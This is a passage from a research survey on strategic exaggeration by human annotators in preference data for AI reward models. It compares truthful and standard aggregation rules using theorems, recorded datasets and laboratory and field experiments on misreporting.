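But if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they always gain by exaggerating the size of their weights, because the overall impact is the average of the impacts that each reported vector would have alone. An annotator controls only their own part of this average, and a longer vector in the same direction makes that part better for them, whatever the others do.

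The next table applies these rules to the three annotators in the humour and detail example.

| | Impact on humour and detail | First annotator's welfare | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average welfare | (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Majority vote on each question | (0, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Standard fit, everyone follows Bradley–Terry | (0.04, 0.06) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
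| Standard fit, first annotator fully consistent | (0.04, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Standard fit, everyone fully consistent | (0, 0.11) | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.07 |

The first annotator raises their welfare from 0.15 to 0.24 by answering more consistently. If all three do the same, the result is random dictatorship. The third annotator loses most, because the noise in the other two annotators' answers had been showing how mild their preferences were. Hossain and Shah found a similar pattern in regression, where if everyone exaggerates under least squares, the result is the same as under some truthful rule.

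This behaviour is dishonest by Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition. But if a developer asks only which response is better, an annotator who slightly prefers A and picks it every time has answered truthfully. On that reading, standard fitting gives annotators no reason to lie in this setting, and the strength of their preferences is lost because the developer didn't ask for it.

The theorem does not remove the failures of unanimity described earlier, which can occur even when every answer is fully consistent. The rules of Wojtowicz and colleagues satisfy a weaker form of unanimity, which requires the best result only when all annotators have identical preferences. A single model that replaces the lottery can match the lottery's total welfare and still wrongly answer a question on which all annotators agree.

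### Top-scoring responses and different questions

These theorems do not contradict the earlier example, in which two false answers reversed the weight on humour even though the annotator's honest answers were fully consistent, because they require the system to sample its answers with the fitted probabilities and to meet the same questions as in training. Of the 15 training comparisons in that example, 3 differed only in humour, 10 differed only in detail, and 2 were mixed pairs on which the annotator lied.

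| How the system is used | Gain per question from the two false answers |
|---|---|
| Samples its answers, same mix of questions as in training | −0.13 |
| Always gives the higher-scoring response, same mix | +0.07 |
| Samples its answers, but 60% of questions differ only in humour, 30% only in detail and 10% are mixed | +0.12 |

When the system samples its responses, the annotator's false answers make the funnier response more likely on pairs that differ only in humour. They also make the more detailed response less likely on other pairs, and the annotator loses more from this than they gain from the extra humour. If the system always gives the higher-scoring response, the second effect disappears, because the weight on detail is still positive. This limitation is serious because developers often use a light penalty λ or best-of-N selection, both of which favour the top-scoring response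 much more strongly than the fitted probabilities do.

In the last row, the mix of questions has changed since training. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may not know the future mix even approximately. Annotators may know it better, especially if they use the product themselves, and could use that knowledge to decide where to lie. A developer could reweight the training comparisons to match recorded use, but would have to do so again whenever use changed.

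### More than two responses

A chatbot can usually give far more than two responses to a prompt. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with three. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Across everyone's pairwise choices, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. A system that picks the top-scoring colour therefore picks red, although three of the five people like blue best.

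If two of the blue supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's wins fall to 5 and blue comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned about this weakness of Borda count, and full consistency doesn't prevent it. But if the system only ever chose between two colours, was given all three pairs equally often and sampled its answers, the impact formula shows that the same lie would leave the liars worse off overall. Blue would beat red more often, but green would do better against both.

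Random dictatorship still gives annotators no reason to lie when there are more than two responses, because the annotator drawn can name a favourite. Majority voting is harder to extend, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and any way of breaking such a cycle can give someone a reason to lie.

### Features and individual preferences

The fixed-features assumption fails when a developer trains a whole neural network. If the score is a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, the equation for the fitted weights still holds for those outputs once training has converged. But the annotators' answers have also shaped those outputs, so a lie can change the features as well as their weights, which the proof doesn't cover. Annotators may also care about something that no feature represents, in which case the formula for their welfare is incomplete.

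Majority voting also requires the designer to know how each annotator would vote on every future question. Kleine Buening and colleagues account for errors in estimating preferences in their theorems, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues leave these errors out. In practice, the designer has to predict most votes from a few dozen answers, and annotators might gain by distorting one answer to correct a wrong prediction about their vote on another question. Even with perfect estimates, people may not have settled views to report. In the kidney data, 23% of comparisons repeated a question the person had already answered, and people chose differently on 6.9% of these repeats.

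Standard fitting has the advantage of using the answers directly, without a model of each annotator. But its truthfulness depends on annotators being fully consistent, which is unlikely when they are nearly indifferent. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the distance between standard fitting and random dictatorship, but the bound depends on each annotator's smallest reward gap on any question, which will usually be close to zero when there are thousands of questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two data sets leaned systematically in particular directions, so it would not average out like random noise.

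The proof requires that people's answers never affect their odds of being drawn. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would violate this requirement, because their odds would then depend on how consistent their answers look. Letting annotators choose how many comparisons to answer has a similar effect, since those who answer more get more weight.

### How the 1/k limit can hold as well

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that truthful methods can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, while Wojtowicz and colleagues describe many truthful rules that are not dictatorships. These results are compatible because they allow the system different choices. The 1/k proof uses one prompt with at least four possible responses, which annotators may rank in any order. Voting by issues offers two responses at a time, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem restricts only rules with three or more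 possible winners. Each question is a duple, the term in Gibbard's later theorem on lotteries for a rule with only two possible outcomes.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility doesn't return when a system answers many questions, even though there are then many possible overall results, because each annotator's welfare is a sum over the questions. With two questions, for example, someone whose favourite result is A on both must rank B on both last. The theorem applies only if people could hold any ranking of the four results. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the same point about older theorems that leave random dictatorship as the only truthful rule. Those theorems allow a wider range of preferences than linear ones.

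The two papers also measure welfare against different standards. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare a policy with the best response available to the system, so a duple does badly if both of its responses are poor. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare it with the better of the two responses on offer, so a rule can be perfect even if both are poor. Any method that relies on pairs therefore depends on where the pairs come from. If a chatbot trained on earlier answers writes the next round of responses, annotators can influence which pairs they see later. A voting rule that gives them no reason to misreport on any single pair may then still give them a reason to misreport overall.

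## Calculations on recorded human preferences

In the worst case, a truthful rule can lose almost all of the welfare annotators could have had. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much one such rule, random dictatorship, loses on choices people actually made. The loss ranged from 16% to 42%, and most of it seems to come from the lottery itself, not from ignoring how strongly people feel. As before, results without a named author are direct calculations.

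### Four sets of choices

The smallest data set comes from 412 Food Rescue, a food-donation programme. Nineteen people with a stake in the programme chose which of two recipients should get a donation, based on features such as distance and poverty. The kidney data consist of choices between two patients who differ in features such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. Visitors to Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. The features are the numbers of each type of character, such as doctors and cats. Community Alignment contains more than 200,000 judgements of chatbot responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had answered at least 20 questions, and described each response using interpretable features derived from a text encoder.

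They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with a penalty on large weights, and treated the fitted weights as that person's true preferences. They also assumed the system would face the same questions that appear in the data. The table compares random dictatorship, in which each person is equally likely to be the dictator, to the policy that has the highest average fitted reward. Welfare is again relative to a coin toss.

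| Choices about | Average vote margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The vote margin is the share of people who prefer the more popular option minus the share who prefer the other. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a vote of 83% to 17%.

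Standard fitting would lose the same percentages if people always chose the option their fitted weights favour and each person supplied the same share of the answers to every question. Under these conditions, it has the same effect as the lottery, as the previous section explained. If people answered less consistently, it could lose more or less.

### Why the losses follow the vote margin

Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to how people disagree. In the kidney and food data, most people agree on whether a feature should count for or against an option, and differ mainly over how much. Random dictatorship does worst when a few people's strong preferences cancel out many people's weak ones, and the researchers did not find that pattern in any of the four data sets.

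Agreement about direction can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is smaller for chatbot responses than for food donations, even though people often disagree about direction when judging chatbot responses. People who want the same things can still vote differently when they have to trade one off against another. Suppose one person gives poverty a weight of 2 and closeness a weight of 1, and another does the reverse. Both want to help poor recipients nearby, but they disagree about whether to choose a recipient who is one unit poorer but one unit further away than another.

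The lottery's loss depends on these votes. If 80 of 100 people prefer A, the lottery gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. If A also has the higher average reward, the lottery keeps 60% of the gain from always giving A, which is the vote margin (80% minus 20%). Over all questions, the share of welfare it keeps is the average margin, weighted by the size of each question's average reward gap. The margin counts as negative where the majority opposes the option with the higher average reward. In the kidney data, the lottery keeps 84% of the best welfare, while the unweighted average margin is 66%. The weighted average is 14 to 18 percentage points higher than the unweighted one in all four data sets, so people agree more on questions with larger reward gaps.

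Some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error. In an earlier example, where the true weight was 0.1, the estimate from 57 comparisons had the wrong sign about 35% of the time. If everyone had that weight, the estimated margin would be 0.30, and the lottery would seem to lose 70% of the welfare even though nobody disagreed. Estimation error is probably most serious for trolley problems, where the fitted weights predicted people's choices least accurately.

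### What the strength information was worth

Random dictatorship loses welfare in two ways: it ignores how strongly people feel, and it sometimes selects the less popular option. Majority voting on each question is also truthful in this setting and has only the first problem, so its welfare loss would measure the value of knowing how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report that loss. Their results show only that it would be at most twice the loss from random dictatorship, or up to 84% for trolley problems.

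A simple model suggests that the true figure is much lower. Suppose that people's reward gaps on each question follow a bell curve of fixed width, and that the centres of these curves also follow a bell curve, centred on zero. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average reward, so knowing the strength of preferences adds nothing. If the average vote margin is M, the lottery keeps a share of the best welfare equal to

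sin(πM / 2).

This formula predicts losses of 14%, 19%, 27% and 40%, in the order of the table. The measured losses are 16%, 26%, 31% and 42%. A model in which strength is worthless therefore accounts for most of the loss in every data set, and majority voting would probably have avoided much of it. The match does not prove this, since other patterns of opinion could produce similar numbers. The gap between predicted and measured losses is largest for chatbot responses, so strength may matter more there.

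### Who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also plotted the welfare of each Community Alignment annotator when choices are highly consistent. The policy with the highest average welfare, standard fitting and random dictatorship each leave some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. In all four data sets, welfare varies least from person to person under random dictatorship. Standard fitting has the next smallest variation, but it is much larger.

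Random dictatorship spreads welfare more evenly because a minority wins disputed cases in proportion to its size. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed averaging people's fitted weights for the Moral Machine data, which gives minorities less. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse a majority and a minority whose weight vectors have the same length. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the two vectors are at right angles, and only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart. It wins 30% under random dictatorship and none under majority voting. Feffer and colleagues also show that if both groups misreport strategically, the majority wins every disputed case whenever the averaging method has a stable outcome (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium).

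Wojtowicz and colleagues multiplied everyone's weights by a common factor to see how the consistency of annotators' choices affects the results. As choices become more consistent, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens under all three systems. When choices are noisy, each system's decisions are closer to random, so nobody gains or loses much. The percentages in the table stay the same because a common factor changes no votes and scales both welfare totals equally.

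A developer could instead set a minimum level of welfare for every annotator and choose the best policy that meets it. On the chatbot data, this removes the worst outcomes but lowers average welfare, and a small number of annotators account for most of the reduction. However, the method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so an annotator can gain by claiming preferences that make them appear harmed.

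The data give less reliable estimates of how particular people affect each other. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much each person's participation changes everyone else's welfare, then repeated the estimate on two random halves of each person's answers. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney patients, but only 0.46 for food donations, 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for trolley problems.

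### Whether inconsistency means a weak preference

All these welfare figures depend on the assumption that inconsistent answers are a sign of weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption, partly with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. They treat a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half did, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

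They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Their appendix supports a lower figure than the 18.6% of reversed verdicts mentioned earlier. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts. The counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine two separate comparisons. Reversals were also unusually likely with these prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases.

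The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues varied the severity of the prompts on purpose, and a careful annotator's ratings should vary with it. Someone who rates the five prompts in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to severity, has a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. Someone who considers only the theme has a ratio near zero. In the statistical model that Ghafouri and colleagues fitted, differences between themes account for more than four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between annotators, as one would expect if the ratio partly reflects the choice of prompts.

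Repeated questions provide clearer evidence. In PRISM, a data set of ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms includes three pairs of differently worded prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

A Bradley–Terry fit would treat all such people as having mild preferences, although some may have none and others may be reacting to the wording. Averaging the fitted weights is still useful because it gives little influence to someone who answers at random, whereas a vote counts that person as much as anyone else. A truthful rule that ignores preference strength therefore also loses some protection against careless answers.

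### Medians and means on recorded answers

Few data sets allow a direct comparison of medians and means. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that no two people in PRISM rate the same item, and that HelpSteer2, another widely used data set, contains combined scores without annotators' identities.

The existing comparisons mildly favour the median. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes models that write statements a group can agree on. Judging the statements by each group's median rating instead of the mean did not change the main conclusions. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) reports that models trained on the median of people's survey answers did as well as or better than models trained on the mean. But the measure was based on absolute error, which may favour the median.

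The privacy study also describes a weakness of the median. On a bounded scale, changing one of n answers can shift the mean by at most 1/n of the scale, but it can shift the median across most of the scale when answers are split almost evenly between the two ends. The median is still truthful, because truthfulness means only that people can't gain by moving the result, even if they can move it far.

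Both studies take medians of ratings, so they do not test the median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

### Honest answers and fitted scales

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume in their calculations that the recorded answers are truthful. This is plausible for most of the data because people had little to gain by exaggerating, but participants in the food study had a stake in who received donations.

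The assumption also means that the measured losses probably overstate how much is lost by using a truthful rule. The table compares a truthful rule with the best policy for people whose preferences the developer already knows, but a developer who uses a rule that rewards exaggeration wouldn't achieve that policy either. For example, if annotators exaggerate until standard fitting has the same effect as random dictatorship, switching openly to random dictatorship wouldn't make the outcome worse.

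The losses also depend on the scale of each person's fitted weights. With the penalty that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, someone who always chooses the option with one more unit of a feature gets a weight of about 2.1 after 20 answers and 3.9 after 200. The person who gave 200 answers counts for nearly twice as much in the average as the person who gave 20, only because they answered more questions. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adjusts users' fitted scores to a common scale before combining them. It runs on Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos. A similar adjustment could raise or lower the losses in the table.

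The form of the reward function matters less. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to the reward function and found that choosing the policy with linear rewards would lose at most 4% of the welfare measured with the squared features included.

It is harder to check whether any of these scales is the right one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* averaged the fitted weights of 1.3 million Moral Machine voters, but could not repeat its simulated-voter tests on them, because nobody knows what they would have chosen collectively.

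## Laboratory experiments and records of exaggeration in use

The theorems establish when people can gain by exaggerating, but not whether they notice this or act on it. Economists have studied this in laboratories by assigning each participant an ideal result and paying more the closer the actual result comes to it. Because they know what each participant wants, they can measure how much each participant misreports. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows people's true preferences, so an exaggerated opinion looks the same as a strong one. As before, results without a named author are direct calculations.

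### A regression game played for money

Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, tested truthful regression on 96 undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Valencia. They presented the game as a tax declaration. The members of each group of eight had publicly known incomes of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. Each also had a true contribution, known only to them, equal to their income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Everyone reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the computer fitted a straight line to the eight reports. If the line missed a participant's true contribution by e, that participant earned 5 − e points, or nothing when e was above 5. Ten points were worth one euro.

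Six groups played under least squares and the other six under a resistant line, which is truthful and here depends only on the three lowest and three highest incomes. Each group played 48 rounds, and the incomes rotated so that everybody held each one six times. After each round, participants saw the fitted line and their own result, but not the others' reports. The researchers used the same random amounts for both rules.

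| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average misreport | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| Misreport at income 2 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| Misreport at income 8 | 2.80 | 1.42 |
| Misreport at income 10 | 2.53 | 1.26 |
| Misreport at income 16 | 4.23 | 1.48 |
| Average slope (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average points per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

People misreported about twice as much under least squares, and the gap appeared at every income level. The lies did not cancel out, and the fitted line was too flat. The limits of the scale probably explain part of this. Someone with a contribution of 2 can understate it by only 2 units but can overstate it by 22. On balance, lies therefore raise the line at the bottom of the scale and lower it at the top. Rating scales for AI responses also have limits, so a reward model fitted by least squares to exaggerated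 ratings could understate real differences in the same way.

The participants exaggerated less than they could have. In the equilibrium that Hossain and Shah describe for least squares, everyone either gets the fitted value they want or reports one end of the scale. A straight line will normally pass through at most two of the eight contributions, so at least six people would report 0 or 24, and the average misreport would be above 4. People also did not adjust their lies to their influence. They lied more at income 16 than at income 8, although a report at 8 hardly moves the line because 8 is in the middle of the income range. If the others are honest, a participant needs to misreport by about 11 units on average at income 8 to get exactly the value they want, but only about 3 at income 16.

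The instructions had also shown the least-squares groups that lying could benefit them. In one example, a participant with an income of 16 and a contribution of 10 raises their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 by reporting 2.3. The experiment therefore measures how far people exploit an opportunity that the instructions explained, rather than how many would discover it themselves. Developers don't give annotators such instructions.

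Under the resistant line, honesty was always a best reply, but people still misreported by 1.32 on average, with little change over the 48 rounds. Misreports averaged 1.34 at incomes 8 and 10, where participants' reports had no effect on the line, and 1.31 at the other six incomes. Attempts to influence the result should have been rarer or smaller at those two incomes, so much of the misreporting seems to come from habit, experimentation or confusion. A developer who adopts such a rule can expect some of it to continue.

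The evidence on earnings is weaker. Perote and colleagues concluded that participants earned significantly more under the resistant line. A difference of 0.35 points per round would come to about €1.70 over 48 rounds, but the average payments they report, €17.36 and €17.03, differ by only €0.33. In the journal version, Perote, Perote-Pena and Vorsatz (2015) claimed only that participants never earned less under the resistant line. If everyone had been honest under least squares, participants would have earned about 3.6 points per round, more than they actually earned under either rule.

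### Budgets decided by means and medians

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked 120 participants in Karlsruhe to divide 100 units of money among three projects, in groups of five. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned 200 points if the group's result matched it, and pay fell steeply with distance from the ideal. Half of the groups used the mean of the five proposals. The others used the median for each project, rescaled so the three amounts added up to 100. For each set of ideals, a group played five rounds in which participants knew only their own ideal, and later three in which they knew everyone's.

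Under the mean, participants quickly learned to exaggerate. When honesty was not the expected equilibrium vote, 21% of votes were honest in the first round without information about the other participants, and 2% were by the fifth round. Over the whole experiment, 6% of votes were honest under the mean and 19% under the rescaled median. Almost half of the votes under the mean were at or close to the predicted equilibrium, which usually meant giving all the money to one project. Participants did worse when the best vote was not the extreme nearest to their own ideal.

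The 19% honesty rate seems low for a rule based on medians, but most of the lies did not harm the person who told them. About 60% of the votes would have been best replies if everyone else had been honest, so at least 41% were lies that would not have harmed the voter in that case. Pivotal voters, whose own vote determined whether they got their ideal, were honest more often. When everyone's ideals were known, they voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Many participants therefore seem to have understood when a lie could hurt them, without concluding that they might as well tell the truth. In a questionnaire, some said they had misreported to irritate the others.

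Rescaling also means that this rule is not strategyproof, and in one case in the experiment a participant could gain a lot by lying. The five ideals were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). With honest votes, the medians are (10, 10, 60), which rescale to (12.5, 12.5, 75). If the first participant reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the medians become (10, 10, 30), which rescale to (20, 20, 60), this participant's ideal. Their pay rises from 32 points to 200. Nobody in this role, or in a similar one with different ideals, found the lie, which required asking for half of what they wanted for their favorite project. The calculation also assumes that the other four participants vote honestly, and most of the time they didn't.

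A rule can fail the definition of strategyproofness and still be hard to exploit. Participants earned 39 points per round under the rescaled median and 33 under the mean, although the two rules had the same predicted equilibrium results. This gives some support to imperfect methods such as the geometric median, where the best lie is also hard to work out. But the protection depends on people having to find that lie themselves, and an organised group could use a computer to search for it.

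### Discarding extreme reports

Figure-skating competitions and some financial benchmarks drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. Many people believe that this removes the reason to exaggerate. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, proved that it does not. Unless the rule discards everything except the median, all participants but at most one still report an end of the scale in equilibrium. (They use a form of equilibrium in which no group can gain by changing its reports together, because otherwise almost anything can be an equilibrium.)

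In the library example, the five residents live at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 of a 12-kilometre road. The town now drops the highest and lowest reported addresses and averages the other three. With honest reports, the library goes to kilometre 4.33. In equilibrium, the residents at 1, 2 and 4 report 0 and the other two report 12. Dropping one report from each end leaves 0, 0 and 12, so the library goes to 4, the honest median. Every trimmed mean of this kind, like the ordinary mean, has the same equilibrium result as a rule with phantom voters. For five people, dropping one report from each end moves the four phantoms from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the scale to 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Dropping two from each end puts two phantoms at 0% and two at 100%, which gives the median.

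Louis and colleagues then tested the mean, the mean without the highest and lowest reports, and the median on groups of five. Participants misreported about as much when the highest and lowest reports were removed as they did under the plain mean, although those with extreme ideals reported values somewhat closer to the truth. Participants were more sincere under the median. As the theory predicts, the more reports a rule discarded, the closer the results came to the median participant's ideal and the further they moved from the middle of the scale.

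This matters for preference data because developers also discard outliers. Wang and colleagues filter stated preference strengths by a different rule, but they also average the reports they keep, so their method has the same weakness. A developer who wants the median's protection has to use the median rather than an average of filtered reports.

### A vote over real money

The laboratory games assign people their preferences, pay them for the result and let them play repeatedly. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, removed all three conditions. They invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to vote on how to divide donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Each group divided €100. Half of the groups used the mean of the votes and half used the median. With only two projects, the median needs no rescaling.

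Of the 140 students who voted, 74 voted under the mean and 66 under the median. If people had exaggerated under the mean, their votes should have been more extreme than those under the median. The average vote, the spread and the shape of the distribution did not differ significantly between the two groups. Giving everything to the workshop was the most common choice overall, so an extreme vote was not necessarily strategic. When asked afterwards, five people under the mean (7%) and six under the median (9%) said they had not voted for the division they really preferred.

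Four of the five under the mean had exaggerated in a sensible direction. One wanted €85 for the workshop, expected the group to give it €51, and voted for €100. So a few people understood the incentive, but most did not act on it. Under the mean, 81% of voters overestimated their influence on the result, so a belief that their votes were worthless does not explain why they held back.

In the laboratory game, 6% of votes under the mean rule were honest, while 93% of voters in the real decision at the same university said they had been honest. Some people may not admit to misreporting, and with 140 votes the comparison between the rules could have missed a moderate difference. But exaggeration would be less likely in the real decision because voters earned nothing from the result, had no chance to practise and had to guess what the others wanted. Some may also have felt that lying is acceptable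 in a game but not in a real vote.

Annotation is usually more like the campus vote than the game. Annotators seldom see how their answers changed the reward model, so they can't learn to exaggerate over five rounds the way the participants in Karlsruhe did.

### Inflated requests at Zara

Researchers on truthful regression often cite the fashion chain Zara as a business example. According to Chen and colleagues, Zara predicted demand for each product at each shop from past sales and information supplied by the shop's manager. Popular items were scarce, so managers had a reason to ask for more than they needed. Huang and colleagues, citing a 2010 study by Caro and co-authors, report that managers frequently inflated their requests in such cases.

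This is good evidence that people distort the inputs to a forecasting system when the forecast affects their own work. But the managers had advantages that most annotators lack, because they made similar requests repeatedly and could see what arrived.

It is weaker evidence that a truthful regression rule would have solved the problem. The theorems require each person to want a fitted value equal to their true value. Suppose two shops could each sell 60 coats, but the company has only 80 and divides them in proportion to forecast demand. Accurate forecasts give each shop 40. If the other shop's forecast stayed at 60, the first manager would need a forecast of 180 to get the full 60 coats. That manager's ideal forecast is therefore three times their true demand, so even absolute-error regression would give them a reason to report the higher figure. The company would also need a different way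 of dividing scarce stock.

Annotators who care about the policy rather than the scores themselves are in a similar position. In both cases, the incentive to exaggerate comes partly from how the organisation uses the estimate, so a better estimator alone may not remove it.

### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Paid annotators probably have the weakest motive to steer a chatbot. Their wages don't depend on its later behaviour, many may never use it, and each supplies a small share of the data. They have other motives, such as finishing quickly or satisfying the people who check their work. If a developer rewards agreement with colleagues, an annotator with an unusual opinion gains by hiding it rather than exaggerating it. None of the rules compared in this report would prevent that, because the incentive comes from the checks and not from the reward model.

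Users have more of a stake because the result affects them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, discuss a ChatGPT feature that occasionally shows users two responses so they can pick the better one. They point out that users know their own questions best, but a company can't supervise them as it does hired annotators. For instance, it can't slip in test questions with known answers, because the users write the prompts.

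Their remedy is to take the two responses from different models, one of which is stronger. If people on average prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where η is 0 for someone who answers at random and 1 for someone who answers with full attention. The company estimates η from each user's record and keeps only the attentive users' answers.

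This method targets careless annotators rather than strategic ones, and it could make exaggeration more effective. Suppose μ is 0.6, so a typical attentive user picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time. A user who picks it every time gets the highest possible estimate of η. An honest user who likes short answers, and so prefers the weaker model's response 60% of the time, is rated less attentive than someone who chooses at random. The filter would keep the first user's answers and discard the honest user's. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account when people's preferences differ, which would help the honest user but would not detect the first.

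Organised groups have the strongest motive to exaggerate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of whom works on the video-comparison site Tournesol, argue that activists, companies and politicians all want algorithms to promote their views or products, and should be expected to misreport their preferences if this is easy. They also note that people are deterred by the information and computation a good lie requires, and by the risk of being found out. Their argument is about incentives and does not document what Tournesol's users have done. It also applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes, since a high position is worth money to the chatbot's maker.

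A group can also overcome an individual's main obstacle, lack of influence. If a group supplies 1% of the answers to a question and always picks A instead of picking it 60% of the time, A's pooled share rises by only 0.4 percentage points. But people who choose their own prompts can concentrate on the topic they care about. If the group supplies 20% of the comparisons on that topic, the same behaviour raises A's share by 8 points, enough to turn a 46% to 54% loss for A into a win. Counting one vote per person would stop members from gaining by answering more consistently, but they could still gain by recruiting more people.

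Public consultations about how an AI system should behave attract volunteers, who are more likely than hired annotators to care about the outcome. The campus vote suggests that volunteers with a modest interest in a result mostly answer honestly, even under a rule that rewards exaggeration. But the vote had no organised campaigns, and each group had only €100 at stake.

None of these experiments asked people to compare AI outputs, and Cai and Li model inattentive users, not strategic ones. Strategy is hard to detect in recorded comparisons because exaggerated choices look like honest ones. A developer could address this by adapting the design of the campus vote. Two randomly chosen groups of annotators would receive the same comparisons, but one group would be told that the system will pool all their answers and the other that each person will get one vote per question. If the first group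 answered more consistently, the difference would measure exaggeration without requiring knowledge of the annotators' true preferences.
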